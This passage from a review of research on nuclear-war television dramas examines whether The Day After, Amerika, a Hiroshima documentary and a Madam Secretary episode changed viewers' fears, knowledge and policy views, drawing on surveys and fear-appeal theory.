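The Levys and the Bartons were already activists, so it is harder to say how many people watched in this way. If firm loyalties kept opinions from changing, people with weaker loyalties should have changed their minds more. Young and less-educated viewers did report learning more or worrying more, but Fiske describes no matching change in what they wanted the government to do. Something other than loyalty must have kept their policy views the same.

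### A film that proposed no policy

ABC's Brandon Stoddard wanted the film to take no political position except that nuclear war is horrible, and almost nobody in the policy debate disagreed with that. A voter choosing between a freeze and new missiles needed to know whether the Soviets would honour an agreement, whether falling behind in missiles would be dangerous, and whether new weapons made war more or less likely. The film barely addresses these questions.

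Nelson and Slem (1984) tested something close to this idea in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*. They gave 370 university students an 18-item questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after it. The students did not know the study's purpose, and the researchers waited until after the second questionnaire to ask who had seen the film. This made students less likely to give the answers they thought viewers ought to give.

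In the first questionnaire, students' attitudes to arms control varied with how much they cared about nuclear superiority and with their beliefs about Soviet intentions, the chance of a war and its effects. After the broadcast, students who had seen the film were more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, while the others did not change significantly on either. Attitudes to arms control did not shift significantly in either group. Nelson and Slem thought this was because the film had left most of the beliefs related to those attitudes unchanged.

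Suppose a student's support for arms control is the average of four beliefs, each scored from 0 to 10 by how strongly it favours arms control. She scores 8 on how destructive a war would be, 4 on how likely it is, 3 on whether the Soviets would keep a treaty and 3 on how little superiority matters, so her average is 4.5. The film raises the first score to 9 and her average to 4.75, a change that a survey would probably miss. Persuading her to trust the Soviets more, so that the third score rose from 3 to 6, would have raised her average to 5.25, an increase three times as large.

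There was plenty of room for that kind of persuasion. In the survey that Christianity Today reported, about three-quarters of the public did not believe that the Soviets would allow the weapons inspections needed to verify a freeze. A film about how an inspection treaty worked would have been far duller, but it would have addressed a real doubt.

Nelson and Slem showed that these beliefs are correlated, but not that one causes another. A student who already favours arms control may come to think well of Soviet intentions because it suits her position. To test this, researchers would have needed to change students' beliefs about the Soviets and see whether their attitudes to arms control changed too. There is also evidence on the other side. Adams polled Americans again around *Amerika*, a much more openly political 1987 ABC mini-series about a Soviet takeover, and according to the Ethics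 and Public Policy Center (1987) he found just as little change.

Even so, the film's silence about policy explains more of the evidence than the other explanations do. Viewers were open to persuasion about what the film showed them, since they became surer of how bad the aftermath would be. A ceiling explains why support for the freeze did not grow, but the film's silence also explains why views on defence spending and disarmament barely moved, even though many people could still have changed their minds on those issues.

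### Whether the questions were too blunt

Schofield and Pavelchak objected that the opinion polls had given the wrong impression by concentrating on attitudes to government policies. Their household survey found changes in how people felt about nuclear war and in how able they felt to help prevent it, which a question about the freeze would not have measured.

A narrower version of the complaint is that the polls measured policy views too crudely. When a pollster asks only whether people favour or oppose a freeze, someone who goes from mild to passionate support gives the same answer twice. Fiske's rule about salience predicts this kind of change. The totals can also hide people moving in opposite directions. If 4% of the public started supporting the freeze and another 4% stopped, the two telephone samples would have looked the same. A panel would show both groups if the researchers counted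 individual changes and not only the overall result.

One study with finer measures got a different result. Steyaert and his colleagues had students rate a subject on scales between opposite words, such as good and bad, agree or disagree with statements, and take a standard test of how far they felt in control of events. The researchers expected the film to weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war, because it would frighten them without offering anything to do about it. Instead, the 63 viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while the 316 students who had not seen the film became more favourable to nuclear warfare.

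The second finding is odd, and "more favourable" presumably means slightly less hostile. Steyaert's team attributed it to the discussion around the film, which they thought had prompted less grim thoughts than the film did. If so, the film and the official response to it may have pushed people in opposite directions. The two effects would then cancel out in a national poll, which mixes people who watched the film with people who only heard the arguments.

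That is possible, but a small study of students who had chosen whether to watch is weak evidence for it. The researchers acknowledged that most comparable studies had not found the same result. Nelson and Slem, who studied a similar number of students in total, found no sign that viewers changed their views on arms control, though they should have if the film was counteracting the official reply.

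Steyaert's team did cite two earlier papers in support, one by Schofield and Pavelchak and one by D. M. Mayton, but Fiske counts both among the studies that found no change in policy preferences. Both readings can be right if the students' feelings about the weapons changed but their policy views did not. A person can come to loathe nuclear weapons and still think the country is safer with them, which is roughly what supporting deterrence involves.

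More detailed questions might therefore have detected stronger convictions or more disgust, but they are less likely to have detected many people changing sides. Schofield and Pavelchak had the strongest case that the pollsters had missed something important, but Fiske lists their own studies among those that found no effect on policy preferences.

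## Fear, hopelessness and the sense that action could help

In their household survey, Schofield and Pavelchak asked about people's feelings and expectations as well as policy. Compared with two weeks before the film, people were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war, thought themselves less likely to survive one and were less keen to survive. Their feelings about nuclear war had become more passive, and Schofield and Pavelchak described the reaction as depressive. But more people than before said they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

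A survey can find that people became less confident and more willing to act at the same time, because its averages may combine two different groups. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 lose some faith in writing to Congress, while 10 others decide to join a local group. Average confidence falls and average willingness to act rises. One person can also change in both ways, by deciding that something must be done while doubting that it will work.

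The fall in the wish to survive may not be a sign of despair. Anyone who had just watched the survivors in *The Day After* could reasonably conclude that they would rather not be among them. Many Americans already felt that way. In national polls, 53% said in 1982 that they would rather not survive a nuclear war, and 63% said so in 1985. The film came out between the two polls, but so did the theory of nuclear winter, so the ten-point rise is weak evidence about the effect of either. People can also give up on surviving a war without giving up on preventing one. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists typically believed nuclear war was preventable but not survivable. For a campaign that needed recruits, the loss of faith in political action was the more worrying result.

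Many of the changes also appeared in non-viewers, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed partly to the publicity. The Soviet walkout from Geneva could also have played a part, and so could the survey itself, since a long interview about nuclear war may keep people thinking about it for weeks, whether or not they watch the film. None of this explains why intentions to act rose most among viewers, so that result is better evidence that watching had an effect. It isn't conclusive, because people who already felt more control over politics were more likely to watch.

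### Why Fiske reported no change

Fiske's review contradicts part of this. She wrote that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought a nuclear war was, or on their sense of political efficacy on war and peace. But she also cites an earlier conference paper by Schofield and Pavelchak, which found that viewers and non-viewers alike felt more hopeless about nuclear war and had less desire to survive one.

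Timing probably explains much of the conflict between studies of efficacy. Crossen and colleagues, whose telephone survey is among Fiske's sources, asked whether ordinary people could affect matters of war and peace, but they started too late to catch any effect of the build-up to the film. Suppose that on 6 November 45% of people felt they could help prevent a war, that two weeks of argument about the film lowered this to 38%, and that the film itself lowered it to 37%. A survey that started on 6 November would show a fall of eight points, but one that started on the evening of the 20th, just before the film, would show a fall of one point, too small to distinguish from chance.

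Schofield and Pavelchak also asked a different question, about people's own political actions. Someone may believe that citizens together can influence a government while doubting that their own letter would matter. Their method was also more sensitive, because they questioned the same people again. So their result on efficacy seems more trustworthy than Fiske's general statement, at least as a description of how the country changed that month. How much of that change the film caused is a separate question.

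Fiske has the better case on the likelihood of war. Schofield and Pavelchak report that estimates of this likelihood changed, but they do not give the direction in their summary. Neither the telephone survey nor the polls that Powell collected showed a rise.

### The distress that mostly did not come

A depressive reaction in a survey is much milder than the distress that professionals had prepared for. The American Psychiatric Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and ABC itself all warned of possible psychiatric effects. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff in response. There was no panic. The hotlines stayed quiet, and Crossen and colleagues found no surge in calls to counselling services, politicians or ABC.

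Viewers felt worse for a while. Daniel and his colleagues gave 37 people two standard mood questionnaires immediately before and after the film. Nineteen watched in a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. On the main anxiety scale, which runs from 20 to 80, the average rose from about 41 to 55. Of the 32 people with complete answers, 28 became more anxious and four became less anxious. Scores for depression and hostility also rose sharply. One man wrote "drained" on his questionnaire and dropped out.

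The researchers asked everyone to fill in the forms again 72 hours after watching. Among the 19 people who did, average anxiety was about 44 before the film, 56 straight after it and 42 at 72 hours. The other 18 never replied, and if they were the most upset, the recovery was less complete than it looks. The sample was also unusual, since 34 of the 37 had at least some college education and 13 were active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war. The activists' moods changed no more than anyone else's.

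Earlier researchers had used the same questionnaires with other unpleasant films, so the results can be roughly compared. Men's depression scores rose by 7.0 points after *The Day After*, compared with 4.5 after a documentary about a slaughterhouse. Their anxiety scores rose by 11 points, compared with 14 after a film of accidents in a woodworking shop. The groups were small and the studies were not designed for comparison, but *The Day After* seems to have made men no more anxious than the woodworking film did. Daniel and his colleagues wondered whether this was because the students thought a workshop accident was more likely to happen to them.

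Oskamp's team found emotional effects that lasted at least a couple of weeks, which is compatible with moods recovering in three days. The mood questionnaires asked how people felt at that moment, and someone can be in a normal mood on Wednesday evening and still say, when a researcher brings it up, that nuclear war worries them more than it used to.

Researchers disagreed about whether the warnings had made the film more or less upsetting. Daniel and his colleagues thought the publicity had softened the shock by giving viewers time to prepare. D. J. Baumann and colleagues concluded from an experiment that expecting to be upset had probably made the film more upsetting, although Fiske notes that Schofield and Pavelchak's results did not clearly agree. If Baumann and colleagues are right, the warnings caused some of the distress they were meant to prevent.

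*The Day After* upset older children more than younger ones, although educators had worried most about those under 12. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner, 1986) reported this from a telephone survey of a random sample of parents of children aged 3 to 18, conducted the night after the broadcast. It also found that the film had not upset the children much overall. Cantor and her colleagues had predicted the age difference because young children react mainly to how things look and older ones to what they mean, so a monster frightens a five-year-old more than a news bulletin about Berlin does. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986) also found, in preliminary data from 126 children in the second to sixth grades, that fears of nuclear war varied with age and responded to events.

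Parents don't always know what their teenagers feel, and the most protective parents had removed their children from the comparison by not letting them watch. Those parents were also more likely to have been upset by the film. They may have kept their children from watching because they tended to worry, or because they correctly judged what their own child could handle.

### Threat and efficacy

Psychologists already had a theory about what happens when people are frightened and see nothing to do about it. It came from research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by showing a serious threat. Rogers (1975) proposed that people who receive such a message judge how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response would work, and that these judgements change their attitudes. He called the result protection motivation.

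Rogers treated this as a special case of expectancy-value theories, which typically multiply how much an outcome matters by how likely it is. If people multiply all three judgements together, making an event look worse achieves nothing when the audience thinks the remedy is useless, because the product is still zero. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) added a fourth judgement, whether people think they can carry out the response. In the experiment, 153 student smokers read made-up essays that varied each of the four. The students were more inclined to quit when the essays made illness seem more likely and quitting more effective, and their confidence that they could quit also mattered.

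Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to explain why some people turn away from a frightening message. In her extended parallel process model, described in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people first judge the threat, and if it seems trivial or unlikely they stop there. If it seems serious, they then judge whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to control the danger, while those who think they can't will control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that somebody is manipulating them.

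Suppose a farmer who lives near a missile silo gets a leaflet asking him to write to his senator before a vote on the nuclear freeze. If he thinks war is unlikely and senators ignore their mail, he throws the leaflet away. If he thinks war is unlikely but senators do read their mail, he may well write, but about grain prices. If he is afraid of war and believes enough letters could change the vote, he writes about the freeze. If he is equally afraid but believes letters change nothing, he stops reading about missiles, tells himself the Russians would never dare, or decides the leaflet is propaganda.

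Witte thought people weigh efficacy against threat, and that past a critical point more fear becomes counterproductive. Suppose the farmer's faith in letters is 5 out of 10. As his sense of threat rises from 2 to 4, he becomes more willing to write. At 6 the danger seems too big for the remedy, and he gives up. When a message offers no remedy, she argued, people fall back on what they already believe about their power to act. Most Americans already doubted that they could much influence nuclear policy, and Witte counted fallout from nuclear weapons among the hazards that combine high threat with low efficacy. Her model therefore implies that a film like *The Day After*, which raises the threat and offers no remedy, should mostly produce avoidance.

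The model fits decisions about sunscreen and condoms better than it fits politics. A person can protect herself from sunburn, but no one can prevent a nuclear war alone, and a person who thinks her letter will make very little difference is probably right. She needs to believe that many other people will write as well. The model also fits protest poorly. Witte lists angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, alongside denial, but the freeze campaign was trying to produce angry protests.

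Carl Sagan did try to supply a remedy. His *Parade* article on nuclear winter, which warned readers against the temptation of denial, came with a box headed "Something you can do". It suggested writing one letter to Reagan and another to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, and the magazine promised to deliver both. Powell points to the mismatch between two letters and the worst catastrophe in human history. The suggestion also reminded readers that the two leaders held the power.

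### Tests on nuclear war itself

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan applied protection motivation to *The Day After*. By Fiske's account, people were more likely to intend to get involved in anti-nuclear activity if they thought a nuclear war would be both terrible and likely, and if they felt politically capable and believed that political action worked. This is a correlation, and joining a group may itself strengthen a person's faith in politics. But it suggests why the film did little to recruit people. The film addressed the belief that nuclear war would be terrible, which most people already held.

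The theory is less able to explain the film's effect on intentions. Steyaert's team had reasoned in the same way and wrongly predicted that viewers would lose the will to act. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers' intentions to act rose even as their sense of efficacy fell. One explanation is that viewers learned from outside the film what they could do. Anti-nuclear groups had spent weeks arranging meetings and telephone lines, and some viewers called them, mostly for information. Another is that stating an intention takes little effort, since someone who tells an interviewer that she will probably write to her senator has not yet had to decide whether it is worth doing.

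A third explanation is that people differ in how they respond to fear. McClenney and Neiss, who published the three studies in the thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, ran an experiment in which people got one of three kinds of message about arms control. One aimed to frighten them, one to strengthen their sense that they could make a difference, and one simply to inform them. Men who got the frightening message were less likely to take action than men who got either of the others, but the frightening message made women more likely to act. McClenney and Neiss attributed the men's reaction to the way men learn to deal with fear, which they called the "macho" response, but this is a guess. If the difference is real, a study that averaged men and women together could wrongly find that fear had no effect.

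In *The possibility of nuclear war*, a psychology dissertation, people who were more distressed about the threat tried harder to escape or avoid the thought of it, but they also tried harder to see it in a positive light. Their feelings, ways of coping and judgement of the threat together predicted how politically active they were.

Some campaigners had reached a similar view from experience. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, had revived Physicians for Social Responsibility with a speech describing what a warhead would do to the town she was speaking in. In 1984 the organisation's director said that the time for such speeches, which insiders called "bombing runs", had passed, and that the staff knew it when someone in the audience interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986), Peter Sandman and JoAnn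 Valenti argued that most people who did nothing about nuclear war had numbed themselves, rather than being indifferent or terrified, and that more horror would deepen the numbness. Vivid pictures of house fires may persuade people to buy a smoke alarm, but they are no use to someone whose house is already burning. Sandman and Valenti recommended anger, love, hope and small first actions instead. They admitted that their claim about numbed people was a gamble, because researchers had hardly ever studied very frightened audiences.

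### What the experiments on fear add up to

There are now enough experiments on fear appeals to test the theory in general. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) pooled the earlier studies and found that strong fear combined with a convincing remedy changed behaviour most. *Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, people who got the more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation than the comparison group, which puts a typical person who got that message closer than about 61% of that group.

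Messages that also told people they could act, or that acting would work, had an average effect of 0.43, about twice the 0.21 for messages that did not. This supports Rogers and Witte's view that efficacy matters. But messages without these assurances still had a small effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. These findings are hard to reconcile with a theory in which fear without a remedy leads mainly to avoidance. They fit the puzzling result from 1983, when more people intended to act after a film that did not tell them how.

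Highly frightening messages also did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison. The difference was −0.05, with a wide margin of error. A campaigner might conclude that once the audience is worried, further scenes of burned bodies add nothing but do no harm.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of reassurance. Messages that told people the recommended action would work had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with this message, 0.31 without). This suggests the farmer's leaflet should use its space for evidence that letters have changed votes before, and need not assure him that a letter is easy to write. The evidence for separating the two is thin, though, because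 only one experiment in their collection varied them independently.

It is doubtful how far these findings apply to nuclear war. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, and nearly half the samples were of people aged 18 to 22. In the 11 comparisons on environmental and social issues, the average effect was only 0.06, close to zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between topics, so the low figure may partly be chance, but it is consistent with fear working better when people can carry out the remedy themselves. The experiments also measured intentions more often than behavior. Of the 54 articles in a recent review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one the frightening version made no difference.

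### Concern and despair

Hopelessness does go with political withdrawal, as the commentators who feared it in 1983 believed. Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman, whose 1986 study Powell discusses, analysed surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and found that nuclear anxiety was two separate things. Students high in nuclear concern worried often about the risk of war. Students high in nuclear despair thought that annihilation was likely and that the human race would probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated, so students who worried often were no more likely than others to despair.

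Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Despairing students were less interested, distrusted political institutions and were more likely to feel worthless and cut off from their communities. It isn't clear that the threat of nuclear war caused these feelings. A teenager who already feels worthless may find it easy to believe that the world is ending, and the same feeling would keep her out of politics.

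After *The Day After*, people thought about nuclear war more and some worried more, which is concern. They also lost faith in political action, which looks more like despair. But the other half of despair, expecting a war, had peaked in 1982 and did not rise after the film. According to Fiske, activists sometimes reported more worry, anger and outrage than other people, but less hopelessness.

Survivalists, the people who built shelters and stored food, thought a war fairly likely, saw no way to prevent it, and doubted that they could influence politics. But they expected to survive it, and they told researchers that they were not worried.

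## Other nuclear-war dramas put to the same test

The results from 1983 might be specific to *The Day After*, which aired after weeks of publicity and took no position on nuclear policy. Researchers have also questioned people about a documentary on the atomic bombings of Japan, a mini-series about a Soviet occupation of America, and an episode of a political drama in which a false alarm nearly starts a war. Each differed from *The Day After* in ways that help explain the 1983 results.

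### A documentary about Hiroshima

*Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* is a short black-and-white film about the two bombings, the damage they did to people and buildings, and the stories of survivors. Granberg and Faye studied its effect on viewers in 1970 and published the results in 1972. Fiske compared those results with the research on *The Day After*. *Nightwatch* (Kim, 2020), a dissertation about the television series *Madam Secretary*, gives further details.

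People who saw the documentary became more anxious about nuclear weapons and less eager to survive a nuclear war. They did not know more about the weapons or think a war was more likely, and Fiske reports that their policy preferences stayed the same.

This is close to what happened in 1983. Publicity may have caused much of the change in people's feelings then, but the short documentary had no *Newsweek* cover or televised reply from the secretary of state, so the anxiety Granberg and Faye measured probably came from the film itself. Viewers also had less reason to discount the documentary because it was about bombings that had happened, whereas Helene Levy could wonder whether ABC's version of the aftermath was factual. If distrust of fiction were the main reason people kept their policy views in 1983, a film about real victims should have changed more minds.

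One attitude did change. After the documentary, people thought it should take more provocation to start a nuclear war. Fiske doesn't mention this result, and it's debatable whether it counts as a policy preference. It concerns when a government should use its weapons, though not how many missiles to buy or which treaty to sign.

The 1983 surveys concentrated on the freeze, defence spending and disarmament, so they could have missed a similar change in views on using nuclear weapons. Those views also had more room to change, because Americans were less united on using the weapons than on a freeze. A film about victims gives viewers a reason to hesitate before using nuclear weapons, but little guidance on how many a country should keep.

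Neither Fiske nor Kim says how many people took part in the study, so the lack of change on other policies is weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive alongside the larger studies from 1983.

### The film conservatives asked for

Shortly before *The Day After* aired, Ben Stein, a former speechwriter for Richard Nixon, suggested in a newspaper column that ABC make a film about life in America under Soviet occupation. Hackett's *The Campaign Against 'Amerika'* describes how the head of Accuracy in Media, a conservative press-monitoring group, took up the idea and how it reached Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive behind *The Day After*. ABC paid Stein a fee for the idea but never publicly admitted that it was balancing *The Day After*. By January 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Amerikan' Way*, critics were accusing the network of trying to appease people who wanted a harder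 line on Moscow.

*Amerika* ran for fourteen and a half hours in the week of 15 February 1987. It is set ten years after the Soviet Union took over the United States without a fight, and Soviet-controlled troops patrol Nebraska under the flag of the United Nations. Kris Kristofferson plays a former presidential candidate whose death makes him a symbol of patriotic renewal. One of ABC's commercials called the series a "call to arms".

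*Amerika* is a useful comparison because its politics were more overt than those of *The Day After* and opposite to them. If a drama pulled its audience towards its own politics, *The Day After* should have turned Americans against the arms build-up, and *Amerika* should have turned them in favour of it.

The series did not get quite the reception its supporters had wanted. Conservatives complained that the occupation looked too mild, while peace groups, feminists and advocates of the United Nations protested against the series for months. Two neighbours in Madison, Wisconsin, organised a petition to Chrysler, which had planned to buy about seven million dollars' worth of commercials, and the company withdrew two weeks before the broadcast. In reply to the series, the Discovery Channel showed about sixty hours of Soviet television, and the talk-show host Phil Donahue broadcast from the Soviet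 Union for a week. As in 1983, many people therefore encountered both the drama and arguments against it.

*Amerika* drew a far smaller audience than *The Day After*. Hackett puts it at forty million a night. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Back in the USSA*, 38% of television viewers tuned in on Sunday, 31% on Monday, 26% on Tuesday and 28% on Wednesday. The Press' *‘Amerika’ flops* (1987), a news item from New Zealand, gives an average rating of 19%. These figures are compatible if the Crimson's count only homes with a television on. If about six homes in ten had a set on, an average share of about 31% becomes a rating of 19%. *The Day After* had a rating of 46% by the same measure.

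### Adams's poll

William Adams, who had led the telephone survey about *The Day After*, polled the same people before and after *Amerika*. His friend, the columnist Ben Wattenberg, published some of the results, and George Weigel repeated them in a newsletter of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute.

Before the series, 45% of the sample thought the United States spent too much on its military, 15% too little and 39% about the right amount. Among the people Adams questioned again, all of whom had watched, the figures were 42%, 15% and 42%. The share who said that Americans took their freedoms for granted went from 80% to 78%. The share who thought the United Nations was doing a good job went from 49% to 50%, although the series had shown its troops brutally enforcing a foreign occupation.

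The United Nations result is the most surprising of these because it concerns something the series depicted directly. Viewers of *The Day After* did change their beliefs about what it depicted, such as hospitals and food supplies. One possible reason for the difference is that ABC, under pressure from UN officials and supporters, broadcast a notice that the organisations in *Amerika* were fictional. People may also find it easier to believe that a nuclear war would leave hospitals short of supplies than that UN peacekeepers would occupy Nebraska.

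Wattenberg compared the series to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. He argued that Americans base their opinions on facts as they know them, and that to change minds, activists on the left or right have to present new facts and keep repeating them. Weigel, who had called *The Day After* "nuclear pornography", accepted the numbers but still thought years of frightening material from teachers, churches and politicians could do damage.

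The only shift of any size was the three-point move on military spending from "too much" to "about right", which was the direction the series leaned. Weigel doesn't give the sample size, so we can't tell whether the shift was larger than chance would produce.

Another difficulty is that Weigel describes the first figures as those of the whole sample and the second as those of the people who watched. If the series attracted people who were slightly more hawkish than average, 42% of its future viewers might have said "too much" before watching, in which case the series changed nothing. This could easily have happened. Hackett cites a 1988 study by Kim (a different Kim), Gustainis and Shoar-Ghaffar, who thought the protests had taught the public to expect an anti-Communist morality tale, and so had encouraged people who shared those politics to watch and kept others away.

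### Why Lenart and McGraw disagreed

Two years later Lenart and McGraw reported that *Amerika* had changed opinions. According to Kim, viewers became less tolerant of Communism and more inclined to support American military strength. *Our House of Cards*, a paper on fiction and political belief, reports that the same research found viewers grew more concerned about the Soviet Union.

Lenart and McGraw interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast, as Feldman and Sigelman had for *The Day After*, so views that hawkish viewers already held aren't mistaken for an effect of the drama. Adams also polled the same people twice, but the figures Wattenberg published are overall percentages, which can't show how many individuals changed their answers.

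The subjects of the questions also matter. *Amerika* was about attitudes to Communism, much as *The Day After* was about conditions after an attack. Adams asked about these attitudes less directly, through the defence budget, the United Nations and American complacency. His question on defence spending also allowed only three answers, so it would have missed people whose existing views grew stronger.

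The two conclusions are also closer than they sound. A three-point shift towards accepting the current level of military spending is small enough for Wattenberg to dismiss, but it could be part of the change that Lenart and McGraw detected. Forty million people were about a sixth of the population in 1987, so a three-point shift among them would have moved national opinion by only about half a point.

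Lenart and McGraw, like Feldman and Sigelman, followed the same people over time, but only Lenart and McGraw found a change in views on policy. If they were right, this supports the idea that *The Day After* changed few opinions partly because it proposed nothing, whereas watching a conquered America for several evenings gives people a fairly obvious reason to want a stronger military.

But the panel doesn't rule out every other explanation. *Amerika* was about seven times as long as *The Day After*, so people who watched most of it had far more exposure to its message. Those who kept watching as the audience shrank may also have been the most open to that message, and a panel accounts for viewers' earlier opinions but not for how open they were to persuasion.

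### A false alarm on *Madam Secretary*

*The Day After* left out policy, and *Amerika* supported a policy mostly by implication. "Nightwatch", the last episode of the fourth season of *Madam Secretary*, which CBS broadcast on 20 May 2018, named the policy it opposed and showed people changing it. That policy is "hair-trigger alert", which keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch at a few minutes' notice. In the episode, the president is playing golf when he is told that Russia has launched a nuclear attack. With only minutes to decide, he orders a counterattack, then finds out that the alarm was false. A delay in the chain of command gives officials time to cancel the launch with seconds to spare. The president makes the incident public, citizens campaign for new rules, and within a few years they succeed.

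Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California programme that advises television writers and evaluates the resulting storylines, surveyed regular viewers of the show before and after the episode. Kim analysed the answers for her dissertation. Of 740 people who completed the first questionnaire between 16 and 18 May, 295 also completed the second between 22 and 29 May. By then 180 had seen the episode and shown, by answering questions about it, that they had paid attention, while 115 had not.

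The comparison group is better than most of those from 1983. Everyone in it watched the show regularly, had not yet seen the episode, and had said they were likely to see it within a month. This removes much, but not all, of the difference between people who choose a programme and people who avoid it. Those who had already watched were somewhat older and less educated than the comparison group, and Kim adjusted for this.

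The questionnaires covered knowledge, attitudes, political activity and the belief that people could limit nuclear risk. The two knowledge questions asked what "hair-trigger alert" means and whether a missile can be turned around after launch, which it can't.

Kim expected political beliefs to affect how people responded. She grouped people using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for people who answer a whole set of questions in similar ways, rather than by party or on a single left-right scale. The questions covered American intervention abroad, general political outlook, authoritarian attitudes, the dangers of nuclear weapons and nuclear policy. The analysis found two groups, one more conservative and hawkish and less opposed to nuclear weapons, and the other more liberal and dovish and more opposed to them.

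Only the second group learned anything measurable from the episode. Knowledge is also the only outcome for which Kim reports a gain in her summary of findings. Surprisingly, the more hawkish viewers learned less even though they had a more positive emotional response after the episode, on a scale that combined hope, empathy, surprise and happiness.

Kim suggests that people took in the parts of the story that fitted their beliefs and passed over the rest. If so, this went further than the Levys' distrust of *The Day After*, because the hawkish viewers of "Nightwatch" apparently enjoyed the episode and still did not learn two plain facts from it. They may have enjoyed it as a story about a president and his team under pressure and paid little attention to the rules for launching missiles. Or more of them may have already known the answers, since there were only two questions and anyone who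 got both right the first time could not improve.

The sample was also small for comparing groups. With 180 viewers and 115 non-viewers, the survey had a good chance of detecting only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more, which is slightly larger than the average effect of the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected. If the two political groups were equal in size, an effect within one of them would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to be detected as easily. The hawkish viewers may therefore have learned a little that the survey missed.

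Viewers can also respond to stories that don't suit their politics. In Lenart and McGraw's research, the effect of watching *Amerika* did not depend on a viewer's political ideology. Kim also describes an experiment by Igartua and Barrios with *Camino*, a Spanish film critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, in which the viewers whose politics were furthest from the film's message changed their opinions most. That could be because people who already disliked Opus Dei had less room to change. The same limit doesn't apply to learning what a technical term means, since a liberal viewer can oppose nuclear weapons without ever having heard of hair-trigger alert.

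### What viewers wrote on Twitter

Kim also collected 3,629 tweets with the show's hashtag from the week of the broadcast and, with a second reader checking a sample, sorted 831 original ones by theme. Most were about enjoying the programme and its characters. Fewer came from people absorbed in the story or struck by how realistic it seemed, including one who wrote "This can happen". Viewers were sometimes reacting to other storylines rather than the nuclear plot.

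Some of the most useful messages came from nuclear experts and organisations, who commented during the broadcast and linked to the history of real false alarms. Their work resembles the viewing guides and telephone lines that anti-nuclear groups provided in 1983. This commentary makes it harder to tell how much viewers learned from the script and how much from the people explaining it.

Tweets show how people talk about a programme, but they are poor evidence of whether it changed them. One person wrote that the decision to launch should be taken out of the current president's hands. That may have been a new thought prompted by the episode, or an old opinion of Donald Trump applied to a new subject. The survey could in principle tell these apart because the same people also answered it before the episode.

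### Reputation and audience data

Reviewers and historians often discuss how disturbing three other films are. The BBC made *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's 1965 drama-documentary about a nuclear attack on Britain, but decided not to broadcast it because it thought the film too horrifying for television. *Threads*, which the BBC broadcast in 1984, follows people in Sheffield through an attack and the years after it. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), directed by Kathryn Bigelow, American officials have less than twenty minutes to respond to a single missile whose origin they don't know.

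The BBC based its decision about *The War Game* on a prediction of how viewers would react. The parent advisories of 1983 were also predictions, and they overestimated the distress that *The Day After* would cause. Viewing figures and reviews of the other two films show how many people watched and how strongly critics felt, but not whether the films changed their audiences.

The same caution applies to scholars who infer effects from the programmes themselves. In *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, a history of Cold War drama on American networks, Underwood (2011) argues that these productions probably confused viewers by mixing fact with fiction and explaining neither nuclear winter nor the spread of nuclear weapons. She and her sisters watched such films as children, and she recalls that the images kept frightening them. The surveys partly contradict her reasonable guess that viewers were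 confused. Viewers of *The Day After* came away with gloomier and mostly realistic beliefs about the aftermath of an attack, and some viewers of *Madam Secretary* learned what hair-trigger alert was.

*A House of Dynamite* is more like "Nightwatch" than *The Day After*, since both are about a president who must decide within minutes with uncertain information. If its viewers resembled Kim's, some of them would learn how little time a president has, and those who already worried about nuclear weapons would probably learn most. But unlike "Nightwatch", it shows no successful campaign to change the rules, so Kim's results are a poor guide to whether it would leave people feeling able to do anything.

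The table covers only the productions whose audiences are described above in terms of measured change.

| Film or episode | Design | Sample | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* | Granberg and Faye's study of the film's effect | People who saw the documentary | Anxiety rose; the wish to survive fell; people thought starting a nuclear war should take more provocation | Knowledge of the weapons; expected likelihood of war; other policy preferences |
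| *Amerika* (1987) | Adams's poll before and after | Viewers only in the second round | "Too much" military spending fell from 45% to 42%, possibly by chance | Opinion of the United Nations; belief that Americans take freedom for granted |
| *Amerika* (1987) | Lenart and McGraw's panel | The same people questioned more than once | Less tolerance of Communism; more support for military strength | The effect did not vary with political ideology |
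| *Madam Secretary*, "Nightwatch" (2018) | Questionnaires before and after, with a comparison group | 295 regular viewers of the show, 180 of whom saw the episode | Nuclear knowledge among more liberal, dovish viewers | Nuclear knowledge among more conservative, hawkish viewers |

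## The rise and fade of the nuclear freeze movement

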